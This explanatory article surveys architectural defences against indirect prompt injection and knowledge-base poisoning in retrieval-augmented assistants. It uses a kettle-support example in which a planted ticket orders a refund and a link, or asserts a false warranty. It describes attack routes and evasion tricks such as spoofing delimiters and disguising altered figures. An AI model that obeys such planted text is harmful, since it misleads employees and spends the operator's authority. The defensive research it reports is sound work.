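# Architectural controls against prompt injection in retrieval-augmented systems

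## How text in a knowledge base becomes an instruction to the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model answers, the system finds relevant documents in a knowledge base and adds their text to the model's input, called the prompt. This lets the model use information that wasn't in its training data, such as last week's price list or a firm's internal manuals, and cite the page behind the answer. Companies use RAG for search, customer support and internal help desks.

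A retrieval-augmented model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as text in a single input, so anyone who can write a document that the system later retrieves can try to put instructions in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the system's operator or user hides instructions in content that the system reads.

### A ticket's path to the screen

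Suppose a kitchen appliance company runs a support assistant for its staff. The assistant searches staff wiki pages, product manuals, customer tickets and incoming email. It answers in a chat window, where it can show links, and it can issue refunds through the company's payment system. A stranger files a ticket. Most of it is an ordinary complaint about a leaking kettle, but one paragraph tells the assistant to refund an order and show the reader a certain link. Some days later, an employee asks the assistant whether other customers have reported leaks in this kettle.

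*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to answer into six stages. The ticket passes through eight steps if we divide the path a little more finely.

The system first copies text from each source into the knowledge base, a step called ingestion. If a ticket form feeds the knowledge base, anyone who can fill in the form has write access, the ability to add or change text that the system may later retrieve, even if nobody at the company decided to trust them. In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses before release, listed broad write access to the knowledge base among its most common serious findings. It gave the example of email, where an outsider can add text just by sending a message once the user's inbox is part of the searchable data.

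The system then cuts each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Chunk size is a compromise because, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, large chunks blur the main point and small ones break up the meaning. A short ticket may well fit into one chunk, so that the system retrieves the complaint and the order together. Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

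All of this happens before the employee asks a question. When the question arrives, the system also converts it into a vector, scores every chunk by its similarity to the question, and keeps the few with the highest scores. The ticket scores well because it and the question are both about a leaking kettle. The system does not factor in who wrote a chunk when it calculates similarity.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and keeps a shorter list. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly, and that chunking and reranking together eliminate many planted texts. A planted text that looks like a genuine complaint about the kettle in question is more likely than most to survive both steps.

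Prompt assembly joins the operator's standing instructions, the employee's question and the surviving chunks into one input. The ticket, until now a database record, becomes part of the same token sequence as the company's own rules. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attributes the added danger of RAG to this step, because insertion is automatic and the model may read the inserted text as trusted context.

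The model then processes the whole sequence and generates an answer token by token. If it follows the stranger's paragraph, the answer will contain the link or a request for a refund. In the last step, ordinary software displays the answer or carries out the request. The model only emits text in an agreed format, and a program around it makes the payment, so a check can be placed between the two.

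### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that OpenAI's GPT-3, told to translate a text, would abandon the translation if the text contained an instruction to do something else. In these early cases the attacker and the user were the same person. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other applications, and distinguished several routes: an attacker can plant text on a page and wait for a search to find it, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it.

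Direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, and indirect injection arrives in material that the system reads while working. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the attacker in the indirect case is a third party and the user is often the victim. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe an adversary almost identical to the stranger in the kettle example, whose only access is control of web pages, PDFs, emails or tickets that a system may later retrieve.

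The difference matters for defence because in the direct case the system knows who is typing and can refuse whatever that person has no right to. In June 2026 Willison noted in his running “prompt-injection” log that attackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. He thought this hardly counted as prompt injection. The bot had a power that it should not have used for an unverified stranger. In the kettle example, by contrast, a check on the person typing would find nothing wrong, since that person is an employee who may issue refunds.

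The pasted text that Greshake and colleagues mention falls between the two cases, because it comes through the user's turn but an outsider wrote it. A system that trusts everything in the user's turn will trust this text too.

### Poisoning needs no instruction

The stranger could also leave out the order. Suppose the ticket states, as though quoting company policy, that the kettle has a five-year warranty, when the true figure is two. When an employee asks about the warranty, the system retrieves the ticket, and the model, which is designed to answer from the documents, repeats the false figure. Planting false statements in the knowledge base so that the model repeats them is called knowledge poisoning.

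Sources differ on how to separate knowledge base poisoning from indirect prompt injection. NIST treats the first as a form of the second. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the point where the attacker first acts, so they count a planted document as poisoning even when it contains commands. Both schemes are useful, but the choice of controls depends on the content of the planted text. A model that never followed commands in retrieved documents would still repeat the false warranty claim, because the claim is data and the system is designed to use retrieved data. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that general defences such as detecting injected instructions or training the model to behave well will not, alone, prevent corruption of the knowledge base.

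### Why databases recovered and models have not

Willison saw at once that prompt injection resembled SQL injection, an older flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless program builds a query by joining the developer's fixed text to whatever a visitor typed into, say, the name field. The database parses the combined string and cannot tell where the developer's text stopped, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command.

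Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name the visitor types. The database parses the query and fixes its structure before it uses the name as a value to compare with stored names, so the parser never reads the visitor's text as part of the query.

Willison hoped for a similar fix, a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs and treat them differently. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he did not know how to solve the problem reliably. In April 2023 he added to the first post that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models available then.

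The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turned this into official advice in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison misleads developers into expecting an equivalent fix. A SQL database engine executes instructions but only stores or compares data, so designers can enforce the difference. A language model only produces the "next token" and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to prefer instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but these methods add the distinction to a system that wasn't built around it. David C therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

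Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) keep the comparison with SQL injection in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and reach a similar conclusion. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Vendors wrap system instructions, user messages and retrieved text in role tags and train models to rank these sources, an arrangement known as the instruction hierarchy. This falls short of a boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models by placing a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt and checking whether the model carried it out. None of the models separated the two reliably.

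In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers on these states, using identical passages in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When a text's style clashed with its tag, the classifiers' output matched the style. For example, they classified text that sounded like a user as user text even inside a tag for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

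Newer models do better on average, but their results vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The models upheld the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when a user's instruction conflicted with the operator's, and 69.6% when text in a tool's output conflicted with the user's instruction, as in the kettle ticket example. Against tool text, the models protected private information and the use of tools better than the content of their answers, so the stranger is more likely to change what the assistant tells the employee than to get the refund.

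One would expect a spread like that from a trained preference, whereas a parser would give the same result every time. The preference can still be strong. In his log, Willison describes a public challenge in 2026 in which some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He considered this real progress but no guarantee against a more skilled attacker.

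*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) tries to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. It applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every token that arrives as data, so the word "refund" has one representation in the operator's rules and another in a ticket. In small models with no training against attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. But the rotation only makes the difference visible to the model, and later layers still mix rotated and unrotated text in the same computation.

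Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that ordinary models cannot guarantee perfect separation of trusted and untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible classifier working only from the model's internal representations has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the minimum error rate is 5%. The representations always overlap at the input, where the same word gets the same vector whoever wrote it. The proof depends on the assumption that they also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model forms its decisions. The proof also rules out only a perfect guarantee,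 and it does not apply where a program outside the model decides which actions to permit.

### The confusable deputy

David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy, an older type of flaw in which a component with high privileges makes a privileged request on behalf of someone who lacks them. The support assistant fits this description because it can issue refunds, and the stranger, who cannot, uses the ticket to try to borrow its authority. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" whose operator can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful, which leaves a risk that somebody has to accept.

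If the model cannot reliably tell the ticket from the rules, designers must choose where along the ticket's path to intervene. Four places have serious advocates.

NVIDIA's team would start with the knowledge base. A company could store outside email and tickets separately, or let employees limit searches to documents written by colleagues. The team acknowledges that restricting what enters the knowledge base often damages the product, since part of a support assistant's job is to read customers' messages. Xu and colleagues also want more work on protecting the knowledge base. In their survey, 42 of 64 attack studies start by corrupting it, while only 4 of 56 defence studies start by protecting it.

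At prompt assembly, the system would label the ticket as customer text and rely on the model to rank it below the company's rules. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trains OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to do this by rewarding it for following the higher-ranking instruction, and Zverev and colleagues seek the same result through the model's architecture. David C acknowledges that marking data makes injection harder. These are all model-based controls, so they work only if the model judges the text correctly.

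Others would let the model err but check its answer before anyone sees or uses it, which is called output validation. A link or image address in an answer can carry private data to an attacker's server (exfiltration), so NVIDIA's team would load images only from approved sites and show employees the full address behind every link. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests for the same purpose, though injected text can still distort the answer. Willison welcomed the mode because its mechanism does not depend on a model's judgement.

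Narisetty and colleagues group together several systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, that put a deterministic control between the model's request and its execution. The control is a rule in ordinary code, so no wording in the prompt can change its decision. The NCSC leans toward the same approach, and David C endorses the principle that a model reading someone's text should keep only that person's privileges. Under that principle, once the assistant had read the stranger's ticket, it could issue only refunds that the stranger could have issued alone.

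## The case for controlling who can write to the knowledge base

Text that never enters the knowledge base cannot instruct the model. It also cannot mislead the model, which is the strongest reason to block the ticket before it is stored. Keeping the ticket out would stop both the refund order and the false warranty claim. The check can also be deterministic, since ordinary code can compare the writer with a list of permitted writers.

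Controls that act after retrieval have to pick out the bad text from the good text retrieved with it. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that this is getting harder, because recent attacks use fluent passages that fit the surrounding documents, while many filters look for passages that seem odd. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models can notice a contradiction in the retrieved evidence and still act on the planted claim. This finding counts against relying on detection, but it supports controlling who can write to the knowledge base only indirectly, because the remedy in that paper restricts how information flows through the system.

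Controlling who can write to a knowledge base may achieve little unless defenders identify nearly all of its writers. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an assistant that directs military drones and robots by looking up policy rules. One planted rule among 60 genuine ones reached the model's input for 17 of 20 test commands.

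### Finding everyone who can write

Harang (2024), then a security architect at NVIDIA, advised developers in the Black Hat conference talk *Practical LLM Security* to treat outside data as input to their application and to ask who else can supply it. Harang considered anyone who can get text into the prompt a potential attacker.

If the kettle company's assistant also searches employees' shared files and saves summaries of past conversations, its list might look like this.

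| Source | Expected writers | Who else can add text |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wiki | Employees | Contractors with accounts; anyone holding a stolen password |
| Product manuals | The product team | Suppliers, if the system copies in their updates automatically |
| Customer tickets | Customers | Anyone who can open the web form |
| Incoming email | Business contacts | Anyone who knows an employee's address |
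| Shared files | Colleagues | Anyone able to share a file with an employee |
| Saved summaries | The assistant | Anyone whose text the assistant has read |

Shared files are easy to overlook because the recipient doesn't have to do anything. Harang described a case in which someone silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim, and that alone let the victim's searches retrieve it.

The list of writers should include programs as well as people. Solanki and colleagues assume that their attacker enters through a compromised synchronisation job, an untrusted operator or a supplier. Their system also writes reports from its own devices back into the store, so a hijacked drone might become a writer. Harang warned about conversation history and memory that lasts between sessions. If the assistant summarises the stranger's ticket and saves the summary, the company's own software has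 written a document containing the stranger's words.

### Separate stores and narrower searches

NVIDIA's red team often finds broad write access, which can let an attacker plant text aimed at a narrow target. This makes the text extremely hard to detect. A passage about one product, or in one person's inbox, may do nothing until someone asks a relevant question. The team often sees such text used as an early step in a longer attack, which may end with a skewed answer on one topic or the theft of the user's documents.

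The team proposed separate stores and narrower searches, which would limit the reach of a stranger's text without deleting it. In a shared workspace, the user could choose to search their own documents, documents from people in the organisation, or everything. For subjects where errors have serious consequences, such as human resources, the company can keep an authoritative collection that very few people may change. Harang proposed pairing such collections with specialised assistants, each answering one class of question from vetted sources.

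In the kettle company, an employee who asks about parental leave would then search only the human resources collection, so the stranger's ticket could not appear in the results however closely its wording matched the question. An employee who asks about leaking kettles still needs the tickets, so the stranger could still influence those answers. Separation reduces the number of questions the planted text can affect, but it doesn't remove the text.

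The choice of store is a deterministic control if the employee picks it from a menu, or if the human resources page always searches the human resources collection. If a language model chooses the store, text it has already processed might cause it to search a different one. A menu protects only the people who use it, so a default of "all documents" would leave most employees as exposed as before.

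"Documents from people in the organisation" can also include text written by outsiders. When an employee pastes a customer's email into the wiki, the search system treats the employee as the author of that page.

### Read permission is a separate problem

Write permission controls whose text can influence an answer, while read permission controls which documents the system may use when answering a particular person. A company that bars outsiders from writing to the knowledge base could still show a new recruit the salary spreadsheet if it doesn't restrict reading. Without write controls, an outsider's support ticket could mislead the finance director even if the company enforced its read permissions perfectly.

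NVIDIA's team traces faulty read permissions to three common causes. Sometimes the permissions were wrong in the original source, and the system copied them along with the document. In other cases, the copying program uses a token (a credential that lets software log in) with too much access. If that token can read every file and the program doesn't preserve each file's list of permitted readers, the knowledge base has no record of who may read, for example, a salary spreadsheet. Third, permission changes can reach the knowledge base late, so an employee who leaves the finance team on Monday may still get finance documents in answers on Tuesday.

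Retrieval makes old permission mistakes more serious. Harang observed that people are bad at setting and maintaining permissions, while RAG systems are very good at search. A badly protected file may have stayed private for years only because nobody knew where to look. Harang advised removing untidy sources until someone has cleaned them up, and meanwhile using the assistant to find files it should not be able to show.

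The two kinds of fault make each other worse. An assistant that follows an instruction in a planted document can read whatever the system allows for the employee who asked, so each document that the employee should not have been able to see is another the attacker may be able to steal. Delay also affects planted text, because if the company deletes the stranger's ticket from the ticketing system, the copied chunk stays searchable until the knowledge base is updated.

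### Provenance and integrity labels

A list of permitted writers helps when a document arrives. After that, the system needs provenance, a record attached to each chunk of where its text came from and who wrote it. A useful record would identify the ticket a chunk came from, the account that filed the ticket through the public form, and the nightly import that brought it in.

A plain record can be wrong or forged, so some designs add cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular secret key approved the file. Few companies can buy this ready-made for their knowledge bases. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered cryptographic provenance for retrieved documents. Amazon's Bedrock returns a source address with each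 retrieved document, and Anthropic and Google offer citations, but the model generates those citations, and they would not reveal tampering with the source.

Provenance becomes a control when the system enforces rules based on it. The classic rules come from Kenneth Biba, who in 1977 described how to protect data from improper change by giving each document, user and program an integrity level. In the best-known version, a program may not read anything below its own level, because bad data could contaminate it, or write to anything above its level, because it could pass the contamination on.

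Applied strictly, that would stop an assistant that can issue refunds from reading customer tickets at all. Biba also described a more flexible policy, the low-water mark, which lecture slides from Purdue University express as a formula. A program that reads a document drops to the lower of their two levels, min(program, document), and a document that the program modifies drops in the same way. Suppose manuals and wiki pages have level 2 and tickets have level 1. The assistant starts at level 2 and falls to 1 when it reads a stranger's ticket. If it then edits a wiki page, the page also falls to 1, so the stranger's words cannot gain level 2 by being summarized in the wiki.

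A third version, the ring policy, keeps every level fixed and lets programs read anything. According to the Purdue slides, it assumes that programs process their inputs correctly and produce output of a known integrity. That may hold for an ordinary accounting program, but a language model might follow an instruction in a ticket, so the low-water mark suits RAG much better.

Labels are easy to attach but hard to track through a model. Narisetty and colleagues point out that enforcing Biba's rules on an assistant requires tracking where each piece of its output came from. A monitor that sees only the requests going in and out cannot detect whether a refund amount came from the manual or the ticket, because the model combines them in its hidden reasoning. A cautious system gives everything the model writes the lowest level found anywhere in its prompt, and a program can then use that level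 to decide which actions to allow. Under this rule, levels keep falling. After a year of edits by an assistant that reads tickets, much of the wiki might be at level 1, and a person would have to review pages to raise them again.

### Checking new text before the search can return it

Checks take time, so a system that takes in text all day has to decide whether search can return text that is still being checked. The simplest policy is quarantine, which keeps all new text out of search until it passes. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a looser policy for systems that need new text immediately.

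In this design, a new item starts as provisional. It becomes trusted if it passes separate checks on its source and its content before a deadline, and a strong result on one check cannot make up for failing the other. Otherwise the system hides it. A hidden item that passes later goes straight to trusted, and a trusted item that turns out to be bad becomes revoked. The search returns only provisional and trusted items, so new items are available at once.

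The design guarantees a limit on unvetted exposure, E_u, which is the time for which the search can return an item that nobody has approved:

E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide

T_p is the deadline, counted from when the search can first return an item. δ_hide is the delay between that deadline and when the search stops returning the item. In one test on the vector database Milvus, with a deadline of one second, δ_hide was about 0.43 seconds at the 95th percentile, so an item could stay visible for around 1.43 seconds. Operators have to measure δ_hide because it depends on how quickly their database applies a change.

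The bound holds only if the timer runs separately from the checks. Xu, Zhou and colleagues simulated a verifier with a fifty-fold backlog. Exposure stayed close to the deadline with a separate timer, but reached fifty times the deadline when expiry had to wait in the verifier's queue.

They then stored 600 newsgroup posts, added planted passages aimed at particular questions, and counted how often the search returned one of those passages while the verifier was running late. The median was 49 without any checks, 34 with background checks and no deadline, and 7 with background checks and a one-second deadline. Shortening the deadline to 0.15 seconds reduced the figure to 1, while extending it to two seconds raised it to 14. When the verifier kept up, the deadline made no difference because the checks finished first.

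Quarantine reduced it to zero, but under the backlog, genuine posts took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with 3 milliseconds under provisional visibility. Under provisional visibility, however, all six genuine new items in each test reached the deadline before the verifier got to them, so they disappeared from the results and typically came back about five seconds later.

For most knowledge bases, quarantine seems better. A support desk can wait six seconds before a new ticket becomes searchable, and an answer that changes when a document disappears and returns may confuse people more than a short delay. Provisional visibility makes sense for something like a live news feed. If a person does the checking and takes hours, neither policy gives quick access to new text, because provisional items would expire long before anyone checked them.

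These results also assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested a real detector on 512 groups of posts that it had not seen. It caught 125 of 128 planted items built the way it was designed to detect, but only 4 of 64 when the planted text came with natural-sounding cover. It also refused 65 of 320 genuine items. The bound covers only the time before text is checked. Once the detector approved a planted item, the deadline no longer applied, and every such item was still visible when the test ended.

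### Removing text after the fact

Some bad text will get through, so operators need a quick way to remove it. The design by Xu, Zhou and colleagues records each chunk's document, source, version and import batch, so an operator can revoke all chunks that share any one of these without rebuilding the store.

In their test, revoking by source, by batch and by individual item each removed all the planted text. The collateral removal of genuine content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. But revoking single items works only when the operator knows which ones are bad. If the kettle company finds one strange ticket, it can revoke that ticket. If it learns that a thief has been using a supplier's login, it should revoke everything from that supplier since the theft, even if most of it is harmless, because revoking less could leave other planted documents in place.

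At first, revoking a chunk only makes the search skip it. The text may stay on disk, in backups and in exported copies. If the company restores last month's backup and nobody has kept the list of revoked items, the search can return the stranger's ticket again. Xu, Zhou and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep that list for as long as any old copy exists, and to apply it whenever they restore or rebuild the store.

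### Strangers whose text the system needs

NVIDIA's team says that products built to read what strangers write have to get their protection from elsewhere in the application.

Defenders of write control can reply that few questions need strangers' text. An assistant that summarises the day's email must read incoming messages, but it doesn't need them to explain the company's travel policy. Separate stores keep the two tasks apart, and provenance labels let later controls apply stricter checks to the summary than to the travel policy. This argument is sound, but it leaves the summary as exposed as before, so write control offers almost no protection to a product that does little besides summarise incoming messages.

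### Insiders with valid credentials

Checking a document's provenance can establish who wrote it, but not whether its content is true. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) gives a short proof of this for systems that check only a document's signature. If an insider with a valid signing key changes one figure in a document and signs the result, the signature is genuine and the system admits the document. The attack success rate is therefore the same as with no defence.

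Patil also shows that a common second check misses this attack. Many filters compare passages by their vectors and reject outliers, but vectors capture a passage's topic far better than its numbers. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 produced a passage whose vector had a similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Patil explains this mathematically. If a passage's vector is the average of its n tokens' representations, changing t tokens can move it by at most t/n times a fixed amount, however large the change in the figure. This assumes the other tokens' representations stay the same, which ordinary language models do not guarantee, so the measurements are better evidence. Of 174 altered passages, none tripped a filter at the two looser thresholds Patil tried, and only one to three did at the strictest.

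RAGShield extracts figures and compares them with the same figures in other documents. If a deduction is $15,000 in three sources and $15,500 in a new one, the system blocks the new passage. American tax values normally change on 1 January, so it also keeps a calendar of expected changes and flags a change at any other time. Patil created 430 attacks by altering figures in passages from five publications of the US tax authority. None succeeded against RAGShield, while a filter based on vectors let 82% through.

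Those attacks changed only figures that appeared in at least two places, so an unaltered copy always contradicted the false one. The method also assumes that most sources are honest. When Patil played an attacker who knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 attempts (30.9%) got through, all by writing the figure in a form that the extraction step did not recognise. Patil tested for false alarms on general encyclopedia text that contained no government figures, so the test doesn't show how often the system would block a genuine correction. The check also covers only numbers, so it would not catch an insider who rewrote a paragraph of refund policy.

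Signatures still help against insiders. They limit writers to a list of named people, rather than anyone with an email address, and when a fraud comes to light, the company can use them to identify whose documents to revoke.

### The manifest and the graph

The clearest test of write control in a working RAG system comes from Yingyan He's November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The test used an assistant built on the British government's official guidance to its building regulations, which suits the purpose because it states checkable values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The defence included a manifest, a list of approved files with a hash for each. When the search collected candidate chunks, a filter moved those from listed files up the ranking and pushed the rest below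 the cut-off.

The system answered 72 questions that planted documents had targeted, three times each. Without any defence, 15.7% of the answers contained the attacker's value in place of the correct one. With the manifest filter, this share fell to 2.3%, the proportion of fully correct answers rose from 42% to 86%, and the system refused no questions. An alternative defence, which checked each sentence of the answer against the passages it cited, cut successful attacks to 4.6%, but largely by refusing 72% of the questions. It also reduced accuracy on questions that nobody had attacked from 90% to 15%. The manifest filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on those questions in the main configuration, but reduced it by 32 percentage points in a variant that used the graph differently.

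The filter dropped every unlisted file, whether its content was true or false. In a closely inspected run, none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents. Some attacks still succeeded. LightRAG, the software behind the assistant, stores chunks and also builds a knowledge graph. When a document arrives, a language model extracts the things it mentions and the relations between them, and writes short descriptions for the graph. The descriptions merge text from several documents without recording which document supplied what. When Yingyan He inspected the full prompt for two of the surviving attacks, the false claim was always in these descriptions and never in a chunk.

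A genuine document got past the filter in the same way. The thesis added a 2026 amendment to the store, left it off the manifest and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the manifest and 3 when it was not in the store at all. The filter had seemed not to reduce accuracy, but only because it was failing to keep the amendment out.

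He recommends checking documents before the system indexes them, treating the right to add documents as a privileged role, and recording provenance for the descriptions themselves. One possible way to do the last is to apply Biba's low-water mark, under which a description that merges an approved file with an unapproved one would take the lower integrity level. The result of 3 out of 20 shows the drawback of stricter admission. Someone has to register each genuine amendment promptly, or the assistant will answer from outdated rules.

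### How much research supports this view

The survey by Xu and colleagues counted far fewer studies of how to protect the knowledge base than of how to corrupt it. Of the four defence studies focused on protecting it, only two try to control or certify what goes in. D-RAG spreads provenance records and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers ties cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. The other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages behind it. A second review, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar imbalance. Poisoning attacks are the largest category of research it charts, at 28.4%, while general defence frameworks make up 14.9%.

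The counts show what researchers have studied, not how often real attackers use each route. They also depend on how the survey sorts papers. It lists RAGShield among defences that act after retrieval, although the system also verifies signatures when documents arrive. The survey's search stopped at 30 April 2026, so it missed both the thesis and the work on provisional visibility. Both studies tested their defences against planted text in stores of 850 chunks and 600 posts, far smaller than even a modest company's knowledge base.

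## The case for marking retrieved text as data when the prompt is built

An assistant that helps staff answer customers has to read what customers write, so controls on the knowledge base cannot keep all text written by strangers out of the prompt. Advocates of marking point out that the program assembling the prompt holds the company's rules, the employee's question and the retrieved chunks as separate pieces, so it can tell them apart without judging their content. Joining them into one text discards that information. The model must then infer from wording and position which sentences carry authority, and an attacker can imitate both. Advocates argue that passing the information on to the model, through marks in the text or training that gives the marks a meaning, would protect even a product that only summarises strangers' email.

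Pant, Lohani and Kumar prove that a model cannot perfectly separate trusted from untrusted text, but the argument for marking still holds. Marking and training are both meant to move the model's representations of the two kinds of text further apart, which lowers the minimum error. Advocates therefore expect marking to reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them.

### Rebuilding the kettle prompt

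If the support assistant's developers build its prompt naively, the employee's question about leaking kettles reaches the model like this:

```
You are the staff support assistant. Answer from the documents.
Have other customers reported leaks in this kettle?
My kettle leaks. [A paragraph orders a refund and a link.]
If the kettle leaks, clean the seal and close the lid firmly.
```

The first line comes from the company, the second from the employee, the third from the stranger's ticket and the fourth from the product manual, but nothing in the text shows this. The manual's line is also a command, though a harmless one, so the model can't simply treat every command as suspect.

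The simplest fix is to put delimiters, such as `<<` and `>>`, around each chunk, with a tag that names its source ("customer ticket, public web form"). The company then writes a rule that the model must never obey anything between the delimiters. This adds a few dozen tokens to the company's rules and a few more for each chunk.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested this repair in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful only if the model did exactly that. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the documents, about 60% of attacks succeeded. A warning in the rules made almost no difference, while a warning with delimiters cut the rate by about half. They still advised against relying on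 delimiters, because an attacker who learns the closing mark can write it into a ticket and make the rest of the ticket appear to be outside the marks.

A system can make the mark unpredictable by choosing a new one for every request. If it draws a mark of *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give odds of about 1 in 24 million.

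Another method repeats the instructions after the documents, so that the last text the model reads comes from the company. The kettle prompt would end with the employee's question again and a reminder to ignore orders in the documents, instead of with the ticket. This adds only the tokens in the repeated text, but it doesn't mark which text came from whom.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compares these methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The table gives the attack success rate on four sets of test tasks.

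| Method | SEP (mixed tasks) | PI-Attack (classifying text) | DataSentinel (classifying text) | Math-Tutor (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Warning only | 30.9% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 25.5% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Fixed delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Random delimiters | 15.8% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |

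No method is best in every column, and random delimiters did worse than no defence on the maths problems. The DataSentinel set has only 178 examples, so small differences in that column mean little. A company that chose a method from a single column could easily pick the wrong one for its own task.

### Spotlighting

Delimiters mark only the two ends of a document. Hines and colleagues wanted a signal that runs through all of it, and they gave the name spotlighting to a family of three methods: delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Datamarking replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character, and the rules explain what the character means. The ticket's first sentence becomes:

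```
My^kettle^leaks.
```

Datamarking reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50% to 3.1% in the summarising test. When the task was to answer questions about a document, the rate with datamarking was 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. The researchers found no loss of quality on four standard language tests. They recommended inserting the marks at random points, since an attacker could otherwise avoid them by writing text with no spaces.

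Encoding goes further and converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which represents any data using 64 plain characters. "The kettle leaks." becomes:

```
VGhlIGtldHRsZSBsZWFrcy4=
```

A capable model can read Base64 text without a separate decoding step, and the text is hard to mistake for an instruction from the company. Encoding brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much worse at ordinary tasks because it made decoding mistakes, while GPT-4 did about as well as before on most tests. Base64 lengthens text by a third, and models split it into shorter tokens than ordinary words, so encoded text takes up much more of the prompt. A simple letter-swapping cipher would be a poor substitute because an attacker could write nonsense that turns into an instruction when the system encodes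 it.

These numbers are out of date, since the models are from 2023 or earlier and the attacks were variations on one crude demand for a keyword. Google later tried the idea on its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. An English token averages about four characters, so this adds roughly one token for every two in the email, and more where a mark splits a word.

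*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also gives a different explanation of why spotlighting works. In Google's experiments, most of the benefit came from breaking up the words that trigger an injection, so that the model no longer recognised them as commands. If that explanation is right, spotlighting partly garbles the attack rather than teaching the model where text came from. The paper therefore predicts weaker protection against attacks in some languages.

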